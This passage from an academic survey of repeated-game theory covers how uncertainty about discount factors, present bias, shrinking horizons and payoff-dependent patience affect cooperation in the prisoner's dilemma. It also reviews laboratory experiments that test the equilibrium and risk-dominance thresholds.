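q ≥ ℓ(1 − δ)/[δ − (g − ℓ)(1 − δ)]

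This is the same as the share of newcomers that grim trigger needs in order to spread in a population of defectors. In Maor and Solan's game, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so g and ℓ are both 1/2. The equilibrium threshold is 1/3 and the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ). For the traders it is q ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), with these results:

| Trader's own δ | Lowest probability that the other uses grim trigger |
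|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 3% |

A trader whose discount factor is just high enough for cooperation will cooperate only if certain that the other trader is honest, but a very patient trader will risk being cheated once for even a small chance of lasting cooperation.

However, q depends on what the other trader believes. Suppose both traders have δ = 0.6 and the seller knows this, but the seller thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the buyer is certain the seller will cheat. A buyer with that belief will cheat, so the seller can put the chance of an honest buyer at no more than 40 percent, and cheats as well. The traders fail to cooperate even though both are patient enough to do so and the seller knows it. The same problem can arise if the seller doubts what the buyer thinks the seller believes, and at every further level of belief.

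Maor and Solan reduced this endless list to three conditions. Players who use grim trigger must have a δ at or above the threshold. They must also think it likely enough that the other player uses grim trigger, while players who always defect must think this unlikely enough. How likely or unlikely is enough depends on the player's own δ, through the formula above.

Several equilibria can meet these conditions. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's δ is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, independently of the other's. A player with δ = 1/2 needs q to be at least 1/2, and one with δ = 3/4 needs only 1/6. If everyone with a δ of 1/2 or more uses grim trigger, q is 2/3, which is enough for both types, and the players cooperate in four matches out of nine. If only those with δ = 3/4 use it, q is 1/3, which is enough for them but too little for those with δ = 1/2, who therefore defect.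 The players then cooperate in one match out of nine. Defection by everyone is a third equilibrium, so players who know how patience is distributed still cannot tell from this alone how much cooperation to expect.

More patient players can even cooperate less. In another example, players with δ = 3/4 are sure that the other has δ = 1/4, players with δ = 1/4 are sure that the other has δ = 3/4, and players with δ = 1/2 are sure that the other also has δ = 1/2. Only players with δ = 1/2 can cooperate. The most patient players always defect because they expect an opponent who cannot cooperate.

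Slight uncertainty about discount factors does less harm. Maor and Solan found that if players in the prisoner's dilemma almost know each other's discount factors, in either of two precise senses, an equilibrium exists that is close to the one under full knowledge. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Maor (2010) showed that similar conditions are sufficient, but no longer necessary, when there are more than two players or when players do not know even their own δ.

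Players can also learn about each other during play. Patient players could signal their patience by cooperating in the first round while impatient ones defect, but a patient player who expects an impatient opponent will not want to risk the sucker's payoff. Maor and Solan give an example in which players start to cooperate after a short signalling period, although grim trigger from the first round supports no cooperation. Blonsky and Probst (2008) studied a related game in which players can choose different levels of trust and so build it up gradually.

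Two players who are sure they both meet the threshold need not know each other's exact δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* extends this idea to more complicated plans. If a fixed sequence of actions keeps every player's remaining payoffs within certain bounds at one set of discount factors, it still does when any of those discount factors rise. One can therefore design the plan for the least patient players who might take part.

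### Private deadlines

A player may also have private information about when the game will end. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) considers two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. The partnership ends when either leaves, and payoffs are not otherwise discounted. In each round, each partner can work or shirk, and working lowers a partner's own payoff by less than it raises the other's.

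Backward induction does not rule out cooperation if the partners' leaving dates are independent, even though each partner knows a date by which the game must end. A partner who will leave after the next round still has a reason to work now, because the other does not know about the departure, will probably stay longer, and will work in the next round only if the leaving partner works now. Both partners work until one of them reaches the last round before leaving, and only that partner then shirks.

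Let s be the chance that a partner stays for another round. Cooperation of this kind is an equilibrium if s² is at least the ratio of what a partner loses by working to what the other partner gains from that work. The condition is the same when neither partner knows any leaving date, so privately knowing one's own date does not make cooperation harder to sustain. If the partners told each other their dates, cooperation would collapse.

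Cooperation is harder to sustain when one event may end the partnership for both. Suppose working costs 1 and brings the other partner 3. If the chance that the partners share the same leaving date is 50 percent or more, the simple strategy fails at every s below 1, because a partner with two rounds left thinks the other is too likely to be about to leave as well. Salmi proved that cooperation is still possible whenever this chance is below 100 percent. The partners cooperate for a long time and begin to shirk at random as their own deadlines approach. Each round in which the other keeps working suggests that the other's deadline is further away. As the chance of leaving in any given round falls towards zero, their average payoffs approach those of full cooperation.

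## Present bias, changing horizons and risk, 1995 to 2023

So far the traders have differed in patience, but each has applied one constant δ to every month and cared only about the discounted sum of payoffs. Some standard results depend on these assumptions, and others need only small changes if the assumptions are dropped.

### A plan that reverses

Economists usually describe present bias with two numbers. A payoff now has weight 1, and payoffs in later rounds have the weights

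βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every future payoff. When β = 1, this is the standard model. When β is lower, a player discounts by a factor of βδ between this round and the next, but only by δ between any two neighbouring rounds after that.

A trader with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 faces a partner who plays grim trigger. When planning for next month, the trader compares honesty from then on, worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in normalised payoffs, with cheating that month, worth 2. Both payoffs lie in the future, so β reduces them equally and the trader plans to be honest. When the month arrives, honesty is worth only 1 + 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.75, while cheating is still worth 2, so the trader cheats. With a constant discount factor of 0.6, the trader would have been honest.

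In general, a present-biased trader stays honest under grim trigger if

1 + βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g

Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 1 − δ gives βδ ≥ g − gδ, or

δ ≥ g/(g + β)

For the traders, g is 1, so β = 0.5 raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and β = 0.2 raises it to 0.83. The threshold is below 1 whenever β is above 0, so enough long-run patience can make up for any degree of present bias in the prisoner's dilemma.

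Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, combine β and δ into an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). A permanent stream of equal payoffs has the same value under this constant factor as under β and δ. At the threshold of 2/3, the effective factor equals 1/2, which is the threshold in the standard model.

However, players with the same effective factor are not always equally able to cooperate. If β falls and δ rises so that the effective factor stays the same, the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink but never grow, at least when players share a random signal. For example, with constant discounting, the traders can take turns cheating if δ is at least 0.25. With β = 0.5, they need δ of about 0.45, an effective factor of 0.29. They need a higher effective factor because the trader who is cheated this month gets the reward next month,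 and a present-biased trader puts less weight on next month, and more on the distant future, than a standard trader with the same effective factor.

### One player, many selves

If a player's plans change, the definition of equilibrium is no longer obvious. Chade and colleagues treat each player as a series of selves with the same preferences, each acting in only one round. In equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its action, given what the later selves and the other players will do. This is the same as subgame perfection under constant discounting, but it is a weaker requirement under present bias, because an earlier self may wish that a later one would act differently.

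Chade and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7. Under the plan, the second player defects for two rounds while the first cooperates. The first player then defects once, and after that both cooperate forever. If the second player instead cooperates in round two, permanent cooperation begins at once. In round two, the second player prefers to defect as planned, for a normalised value of 8/7, rather than cooperate, for a value of 1. But seen from round one, defecting in round two is worth only 44/49 and cooperating is still worth 1, so in round one the second player would like to commit to cooperating in round two.

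The conflict disappears if the players answer early cooperation with permanent defection instead of rewarding it. Chade and colleagues prove that players can always repair a plan this way, by answering every departure with the offender's worst equilibrium. A departure can then bring only an immediate gain, followed by a loss. A self that resists this temptation on the day would also have resisted it in advance, when the immediate gain counted for less. Present bias therefore makes some plans impossible to sustain, but players can carry out the remaining plans without conflict between their earlier and later selves. A person who saves or diets alone has no such remedy, because nobody else can change the consequences of a lapse.

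### Punishments that players put off

Present bias does more harm to punishments that begin with a loss and end with a reward. In Abreu's example of two firms, both flood the market for one round, losing 15 each, and then earn 10 in every later round. A firm that refuses to take part gets 0 now and faces the same punishment a round later. It therefore takes part if

−15 + 10βδ ≥ −15βδ

or βδ ≥ 0.6. At β = 1 this is the familiar threshold of 0.6. At β = 0.5 no δ is high enough, because a firm always prefers to start the punishment next month. The firms can still sustain low output by threatening to return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, but this requires a δ of about 0.77.

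Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, study firms that must all act alike, under almost any pattern of discounting. The best agreement the firms can sustain is still a constant one, but the harshest credible punishment may have to move in cycles. For some kinds of present bias, that punishment leaves each firm with more than its minmax payoff even when the firms are very patient. They also point out a weakness of β. It applies to everything after the current round, whether a round lasts a second or a year, so its value should presumably change when rounds become shorter.

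In some games more patience removes equilibrium payoffs, which cannot happen under constant discounting with a shared random signal. Chade and colleagues give an example with δ = 0.7 in which the harshest punishment gives a player −1 now and up to 1 in every later round. A player who refuses it gets 0 now and 2/11 in every later round. When β is 11/21, the future has a total weight of 0.55, so refusing is worth 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.1. When β rises to 12/21, refusing is worth about 0.104. The punishment must be worth at least as much as refusing it, so the player's lowest equilibrium payoff rises and the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks.

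In the standard model, the players could respond to a refusal by threatening to repeat the same punishment, which at 0.1 is worse than 2/11. That does not help here, because the initial loss has a weight of 0.45 in the round when it occurs but only 0.3 in the round before. Deterrence depends on how bad the punishment looks in advance, and it looks milder then than when a player has to undergo it.

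This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma. The harshest punishment there is permanent defection, which gives each player 0 in every round and so is equally bad from any date. Chade and colleagues prove that in such games, where a pure-strategy equilibrium of the one-shot game gives every player the minmax payoff, raising either β or δ can add equilibrium payoffs but never removes any. The folk theorem holds more widely, because Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies still work when β and δ both approach 1.

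### Horizons that shrink

Under grim trigger, honesty is worthwhile whenever the weights on all later rounds add up to at least g. If the traders discount only because trade may end, this sum is the expected number of further exchanges, which must be at least 1 in every month they are to be honest.

A single risky month need not prevent cooperation. If a new partnership has a 30 percent chance of reaching its second exchange and a 95 percent chance of continuing after each later one, the traders can initially expect 0.3 × 20 = 6 further exchanges. They can be honest from the beginning, even though that 30 percent chance is well below the usual threshold of 1/2.

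A lasting decline in the discount factor does more damage to cooperation. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the discount factor falls towards zero, for instance because each further meeting becomes less likely than the last. For the traders, the expected number of further exchanges must eventually fall below 1 and stay there. From then on they cheat regardless of what happened before, and cooperation unravels back to the first month. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show more generally that if each player has a finite number of actions and the stage game has a single equilibrium, the players repeat that equilibrium in every round, even though the game has no last round.

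Cooperation can fail even if the discount factor never falls to zero. Benoît and Krishna set it to 1/2 + γᵗ/2 in round t, so it falls slowly towards 1/2 when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.999, it begins at 0.9995 and stays above 0.6 for about 1,600 rounds. If g is 1, players can support any feasible payoffs above the minmax level once γ is close enough to 1. But if g is 1.5, for which the usual threshold is 0.6, defection in every round is the only equilibrium at any γ. An observer who measured the discount factor in the early rounds would find it far above the threshold and wrongly expect cooperation to be possible.

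### Cooperating a little less each time

Bernheim and Dasgupta found that players can keep cooperating even as the discount factor falls toward zero, if they can choose how much to cooperate. Suppose two traders exchange parcels, and each can pack with extra care x, which is worth x to the other trader and costs the packer x². If they met only once, neither would take any extra care. But if the chance of another exchange is 1/2 after the first, 1/4 after the second, 1/8 after the third, and so on, they can provide care of 1/4 in the first exchange, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, with both stopping for good if either provides less.

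A trader who skimps in the first month saves 1/16 and loses future gains worth the same amount. In the second month, the saving and the loss are both 1/64, and they stay equal in every later month. The plan is therefore an equilibrium. It works because a little care burdens a trader far less than it benefits the other, so even a very small chance of another exchange can be enough to sustain a little care. A trader who can only cheat or be honest does not have the option of taking just a little care.

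How quickly the future can shrink has a limit. The plan needs the square of today's care to be no more than tomorrow's care times the chance that tomorrow comes. If that chance falls too fast, tomorrow's care would have to be impossibly large. For smooth games with a single, inefficient equilibrium, Benoît and Krishna state Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition as

Σ 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ > −∞

where δₜ is the discount factor in round t and the sum runs over all rounds. Halving the chance each time, as in the example, meets the condition. Squaring it each time, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, does not.

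If the last round is known, this gradual decline cannot happen, because backward induction rules out any care from the first month on. The traders need something at stake after the last exchange. Benoît and Krishna suggest a joint bank account. Both players pay in at the start, and after the last round each announces how to divide the balance. If the announcements match, they divide it that way, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any division that both expect is an equilibrium, so they can share equally if both were honest and give everything to the victim if one cheated. For the traders, a final share of slightly more than 2 each outweighs the gain from cheating in the tenth month. Benoît and Krishna think the gold watch some companies give retiring employees may serve the same purpose.

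The standard conclusions are more robust when the discount factor changes over time without permanently shrinking. Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, prove that the folk theorem holds if the discount factors of all rounds approach 1 together. When players see each other's actions, their proof also covers players whose plans change over time. Barlo and Ürgün (2011) let the discount factor move at random and sometimes come arbitrarily close to zero. The folk theorem still holds, but in every equilibrium the players will almost certainly go through a run of one-shot equilibrium play of any given length eventually. Even the best agreement between traders in this setting includes occasional long spells of cheating, so such a spell does not prove that the agreement is over.

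### Patience that depends on payoffs

Lehrer and Pauzner's players gained by trading early payoffs for later ones because they differed in patience from the start. Kochov and Song show that identical players can gain too, if a player's patience depends on what the player has just received. In their main model, the normalised value of a plan is

V = (1 − δ(a))v(a) + δ(a)V′

where v(a) is the value of receiving today's outcome a forever, V′ is the value of the plan from the next round on, and δ(a) is a discount factor that depends on a.

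Suppose that good months make both traders less patient:

| Payoff this month | δ after it | Weight on this month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Steady honesty is still worth 3 to each trader. If they take turns cheating, the trader who cheats first values the plan at V₅ = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7V₀, and the other values it at V₀ = 0.9V₅. Solving the two equations gives about 4.05 and 3.65. Both do better than with steady honesty because each gives a month of 5 three times the weight of a month of 0. With a constant δ of 0.75, the same plan was worth only 2.86 to the first cheater and 2.14 to the other.

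The plan is also an equilibrium if any departure from it leads to permanent mutual cheating, which is worth 1. Kochov and Song find that in other cases the efficient plan is for one player to defect for a while and then for both to cooperate permanently. In both cases, the player who does worse at first does better later, so if the players are patient enough, a plan that is attractive at the start remains attractive.

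These traders also care about how risk is spread over time. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both are honest or the seller cheats an honest buyer. If they toss once and keep the result for good, the buyer can expect 1.5 and the seller 4, as in the standard model. If they toss again every month, the values rise to 2 and 4.2. Kochov and Song prove that players who become less patient after good outcomes always prefer repeated tosses to a single toss.

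Suppose instead that good months make the traders more patient, with δ at 0.9 after a payoff of 5 and 0.7 after a payoff of 0. Taking turns is then worth only 1.35 to the trader who cheats first and 0.95 to the other, who could secure 1 by always cheating. These traders prefer a single toss, but a buyer who loses it would get 0 forever by going along with the result, and so will cheat instead.

This reasoning rules out most of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller who does better early on becomes more patient than the buyer. Efficiency then requires giving the seller even more later, until the buyer is cheated every month, which no buyer will accept, however patient. Kochov and Song prove that mutual cooperation in every round is then the only efficient outcome that players can sustain. Inefficient equilibria remain, including permanent defection, so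 the result does not guarantee that players will cooperate.

Economists disagree about whether it is more realistic to assume that better-off people are more patient or less patient. Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that present needs weigh more heavily on people who have little, which would make the better-off more patient. Milton Friedman favoured the opposite assumption in 1969. Kochov and Song cite a 2011 experiment by Ifcher and Zarghamee in which happier people discounted the future less. This result loosely supports Fisher.

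Attitudes to risk can matter even if δ is constant. Kochov and Song also study preferences that separate a dislike of risk from a dislike of payoffs that vary over time. Players who dislike risk more than variation over time can again gain from trade over time. In a game with four outcomes and δ above 3/4, their efficient plans involve no meaningful randomness. If players dislike variation more, steady cooperation is again the only efficient outcome they can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma.

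A version of the folk theorem still holds when patience depends on payoffs. If no two players rank all constant plans alike, sufficiently patient players can support any plan that keeps each player's remaining payoffs above the minmax level by some fixed margin at every date. This condition generally has to be checked in every round, whereas with a constant common δ one check at the start is enough, because players can reach any feasible payoffs by mixing outcomes in the same proportions every round.

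## Laboratory tests with people, 1978 to 2026

Laboratory experiments can test whether people cooperate once δ is above the equilibrium threshold, which cannot be determined from theory alone. Experimenters can set δ and change it while keeping everything else the same. Records of real markets rarely help answer this question, because outsiders can seldom observe the firms' discount factors or what each firm knew about the others.

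### Random stopping

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual method in 1978. After every round, a random draw decides whether the same two people play again. Both know the probability of another round, which serves as the discount factor δ. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or four at δ = 0.75. Sessions usually last about an hour and people collect their money at the end, so impatience plays almost no part, and the experiments mainly test how people respond to the chance of another round.

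Roth and Murnighan found that δ had only a weak effect on cooperation. With their payoffs (g = ℓ = 0.5), cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 1/3. In the first round, 19 percent of subjects cooperated at δ = 0.105, 30 percent at δ = 0.5 and 36 percent at δ = 0.895. In their 1983 follow-up, the figures were 18, 37 and 29 percent, so people cooperated less at the highest δ than at the middle one. Roth concluded in 1995 that the results "remain equivocal".

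The design probably hid part of the effect. Subjects played against the experimenter instead of each other. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) point out in *Facing the Grim Truth* that the 1978 subjects knew their opponent followed a program, but not that the program was tit for tat. Roth and Murnighan also gave a prize to the best player instead of paying for points, so one subject could win only if the others lost. Each subject played one repeated game at each δ and had no chance to learn from experience.

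### Random stopping compared with fixed lengths

A higher δ also makes games longer on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games even if they ignore the threat of losing future gains. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the effect of this threat from the effect of length. In half of the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to determine whether the game continued, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, everyone knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths at those probabilities.

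The 390 subjects, all students in Los Angeles, earned money in proportion to their points. They played several repeated games, called matches, each with a new partner. Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that nothing a student did in one match could affect how that student's later partners behaved. The table shows how many cooperated from the fourth match on, when students had done most of their learning.

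| Expected rounds | Random stopping, first round | Fixed length, first round | Fixed length, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% |

Students cooperated more at both lengths when the game had an open end. In the fourth round, 35 percent cooperated if the game might continue, compared with 11 percent if they knew it was the last round. Length also matters. In the first round of a game with exactly four rounds, 35 percent cooperated, although backward induction implies that nobody should. This fits the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which slight doubt about the opponent makes early cooperation worthwhile. Later evidence is more mixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a study of contributions to a public good in which people gave no more under random stopping than under a fixed length, although their contributions fell more sharply towards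 a known end.

Dal Bó also tested the equilibrium threshold, using two similar-looking sets of payoffs. One has g = 1.17 and ℓ = 0.83, and the other swaps these values. The thresholds are 0.54 and 0.45, so at δ = 1/2 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the smaller g. Both students cooperated in 19 percent of rounds with the smaller g and in 3 percent with the larger. In one-shot games, the payoffs with the smaller g did not produce more cooperation.

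At δ = 1/2, players can take turns cheating in equilibrium only with the larger g, so the theory predicts that exactly one student will cooperate more often in that game. This prediction did less well. Exactly one student cooperated in 29 percent of rounds with the larger g and 26 percent with the smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students could not talk to each other, which makes it hard to agree on who cheats first.

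### The pooled data

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In every experiment, players saw each other's actions and kept the same partner throughout a match, and each subject could play at least seven matches under the same conditions. They focus on the first round of each match, because later choices depend on what the partner has done and many matches end early.

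From these data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would have cooperated with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs if they had gained experience.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for the first match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

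In the first match, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 14 percentage points to the cooperation rate, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan observed. By the fifteenth match, it adds 61 points. People learn to defect when another round is unlikely and to cooperate when it is likely. For the traders' payoffs, the same estimates imply that 43 percent would cooperate in the fifteenth match at δ = 0.5, 64 percent at δ = 0.75 and 75 percent at δ = 0.9.

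The figures for the fifteenth match come from fewer people, 1,030 compared with 2,305 for the seventh, because many experiments had stopped by then. But the same trends are visible from the first match on. Most of the subjects came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but the two found that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

The equilibrium threshold distinguishes fairly well between experiments with more and less cooperation. In the first match, 51 percent of subjects cooperated where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium and 34 percent where it could not. In the fifteenth, the figures were 53 and 17 percent, so the gap widened almost entirely because people stopped cooperating where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Cooperation also varied widely among the experiments where it could be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.875 with g and ℓ both 1/3, 86 percent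 cooperated in the seventh match. At δ = 0.75 with g = 1 and ℓ = 8, hardly anyone did, although δ was well above the equilibrium threshold of 1/2.

### The risk-dominance threshold

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. But ℓ matters to strangers in a laboratory because they cannot be certain of each other's cooperation, and in the pooled data a higher ℓ clearly reduces cooperation.

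Game theorists have a standard way to allow for this doubt. In a game with two strategies, one of them is risk dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed looking at only two, grim trigger and "always defect". Maor and Solan's players chose between the same two. If the opponent is equally likely to use either, their condition for choosing grim trigger becomes

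½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½ℓ ≥ ½(1 + g)

Doubling both sides and moving ℓ to the right gives 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ, or

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

This is the risk-dominance threshold. For the traders, it is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, compared with an equilibrium threshold of 0.5. With g = 1 and ℓ = 8, it is 0.9, which helps explain why people defected at δ = 0.75.

For a fixed δ, the basin of "always defect" measures how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. It is the highest probability of meeting grim trigger at which defecting is still the best choice. Maor and Solan's formula gives the basin for any δ at or above the equilibrium threshold, and below that threshold it is 1. At the risk-dominance threshold, it is one half. For the traders at δ = 0.75, it is 0.2, but it would be 0.8 if ℓ were 8.

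Replacing grim trigger with tit for tat in this calculation gives the same threshold, because tit for tat earns the same as grim trigger both against itself and against constant defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that "always defect", grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most subjects in 15 of the 17 treatments in which researchers had identified strategies. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Tit for tat was popular even though its threats are usually not credible.

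In the fifteenth match, 63 percent of subjects cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 percent where it was not. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as little as in one-shot games. In one experiment, subjects wrote down their strategies in games with g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, where the thresholds are 0.72 for equilibrium and 0.82 for risk dominance. At δ = 0.75, between the two thresholds, 47 percent chose "always defect", only slightly fewer than the 53 percent at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, above both, only 14 percent chose it.

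### Why neither threshold guarantees cooperation

In two of the experiments at δ = 0.875, cooperation was risk dominant, yet only about a third of subjects cooperated in the seventh match. More experience does not always increase cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports on 266 students who played between 23 and 77 matches each, with two values of δ and three values of the reward R. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to the level of one-shot games. Where it was risk dominant, it rose on average, but in several sessions it fell and ended far from full cooperation. Cooperation reached high levels only where both R and δ were high enough.

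Risk dominance is calculated as if each player believed there was a one-half chance that a partner would cooperate, but real players start with their own beliefs and revise them. Suppose the traders at δ = 0.75 belong to a population in which only 15 percent are willing to cooperate. A trader who knows this does better to defect, even though δ is above both thresholds. If 30 percent are willing, the trader does better to cooperate. Populations that start on different sides of the basin's edge can therefore diverge as people learn from the partners they meet.

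The pooled data show this kind of learning. If a subject's last partner began by cooperating, the subject was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next match by cooperating, usually with a different partner. Subjects were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though match length was random and gave them no new information about δ. Most of them understood the odds. When Dal Bó asked students how long a match would last, the average guesses were 1.96 rounds at δ = 1/2 and 3.81 at δ = 3/4. The correct answers were 2 and 4.

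Students' earlier games also affected how often they cooperated in Dal Bó's main experiment. At δ = 1/2, students who had just played at δ = 3/4 cooperated in 38 percent of their choices, while those who had just played one-shot games cooperated in 15 percent. No one could have predicted this difference from the payoffs and δ alone.

The size of the basin of attraction of always defecting predicts cooperation better than whether cooperation is risk-dominant. By the fifteenth match, the basin's size had no clear effect on cooperation where it was above one half. Below that, each reduction of 0.1 was associated with roughly 11 percentage points more cooperation. Blonski and colleagues proposed another measure, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. We can't tell from the existing data which measure predicts better, because the two rise and fall almost together across the experiments.

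Personal traits explain little of the remaining variation in cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender, economics training or patience in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Generosity, measured by how much people gave away in a separate task, predicted cooperation only in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In another experiment, players could choose different actions depending on whether the current round was the last. They cooperated more when it was not. Most people therefore seem to cooperate to secure their partner's cooperation later.

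### Is random stopping the same as discounting?

In theory, a risk-neutral player should treat a 75 percent chance of another round exactly like a certain round whose payoffs are a quarter smaller. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested this with 192 students and four ways of producing δ = 0.75:

- Random stopping: each round is followed by another with probability 0.75.
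- Shrinking payoffs, then random stopping: four rounds are certain, with payoffs falling by a quarter each time, and random stopping begins after that.
- Blocks: subjects play four rounds at a time and learn only afterwards whether the match had already ended, in which case the extra rounds do not count.
- Shrinking payoffs, then a final choice: after four certain rounds, subjects choose once between two options whose payoffs equal the future value of grim trigger and of "always defect".

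In the first 12 matches, g and ℓ were both 0.4 and δ was far above both thresholds. In the last six matches, a lower reward raised the equilibrium threshold to 0.86, above δ, so mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium.

| First-round cooperation | Can be an equilibrium | Cannot be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Random stopping | 75% | 20% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random stopping | 53% | 25% |
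| Blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then a final choice | 68% | 18% |

Cooperation fell sharply under every method when it stopped being an equilibrium, so the main conclusion about the threshold does not depend on random stopping, though the level of cooperation does. Significantly fewer people cooperated with shrinking payoffs followed by random stopping than with random stopping alone, although δ was the same and the matches were longer. An estimated 46 percent used strategies that begin by defecting, compared with 18 percent under random stopping alone. The share using grim trigger fell from 32 to 10 percent, while more people used a suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the other player.

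The final choice has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, so players could use it to reward earlier cooperation, much like Benoît and Krishna's joint bank account. With experience, they stopped doing so. Most chose the better option whatever had happened before, and cooperation fell steadily over the first four rounds, as it does in games with a known end. In late matches, a player who had cooperated in the first round was only 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the fifth if the partner had cooperated too, compared with 62 points under the other three methods.

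Random stopping is a fair test of whether the future matters, but it probably overstates how much people would cooperate if their payoffs shrank from round to round. The evidence for this overstatement comes from about 50 people per method at a single δ. Shrinking payoffs do not reproduce impatience either, since everyone still collects the money on the same day. Attitudes to risk seem to be a smaller problem. Sherstyuk and colleagues found similar behaviour whether they paid for all rounds or only the last, although people who dislike risk should behave differently in the two cases.

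### Playing against a known strategy

If doubt about the other player is what prevents cooperation, people should do much better without it. Duffy and colleagues had people play against a computer, told them that it used grim trigger, and showed them its next move before each choice. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so g = 1 and the equilibrium threshold was 1/2, as it was for the traders. Because the computer's strategy was fixed, each subject had only one best plan, which was to always cooperate if δ was above 1/2 and always defect if it was below.

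The study covered 100 students and 149 online workers, each of whom played 24 matches at six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7. Another 101 students later played at values up to 0.85. Only two of the first students, one online worker and three of the later students followed the best plan in every round, which required 48 choices without a mistake, or 99 for the later group. Even by a looser standard of about seven choices in eight, only 10 percent of the first students, 11 percent of the workers and 17 percent of the later students succeeded.

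Cooperation rose with δ, but gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. Among the first students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. At δ = 0.4, where defecting is best, about half of each group cooperated. From the pooled data, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation among experienced subjects playing against other people would rise only from 16 to 63 percent over the same range, so removing doubt about the opponent seems to have made people more responsive to δ.

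One of the two common mistakes in later rounds was to cooperate after having already defected. This could not benefit the player, because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. More than half of each group did this at least once, though it became rarer with experience.

The other mistake became more frequent. Many people cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the match was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing". It makes no sense under random stopping, because the chance of another round never changes. In one match at δ = 0.85, with an expected length of between six and seven rounds, a student cooperated five times and defected in the sixth. The match lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 390 points in the last ten, when cooperating would have earned 750.

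End-timing complicates the study of matches between people. Researchers usually attribute defection after mutual cooperation to error or a complicated strategy, but the player may be betting that the match is about to end. End-timing also means that people do not apply a constant δ, even when the experimenter sets and announces one. However, these subjects switched between values of δ far more often than subjects who played dozens of matches at a single value, so they had less opportunity to learn.

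### Larger groups

Cooperation is usually harder in larger groups, but in most experiments the equilibrium threshold also rises with the number of players, so the cause could be group size itself or the higher threshold. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the threshold constant across group sizes. If a fraction c of the other players cooperates, a cooperator earns c − (1 − c)ℓ and a defector earns c(1 + g). A player who defects alone therefore gains g in a group of any size, and the threshold stays at g/(1 + g).

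The risk-dominance threshold does rise. Suppose that each of the other N − 1 players is equally likely to use grim trigger or "always defect", independently of the rest. Cooperating costs a player ½(g + ℓ) on average in the first round. It leads to lasting cooperation only if all the others use grim trigger, which has probability (½)ᴺ⁻¹. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good if

(½)ᴺ⁻¹ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ½(g + ℓ)

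which gives

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/[g + ℓ + (½)ᴺ⁻²]

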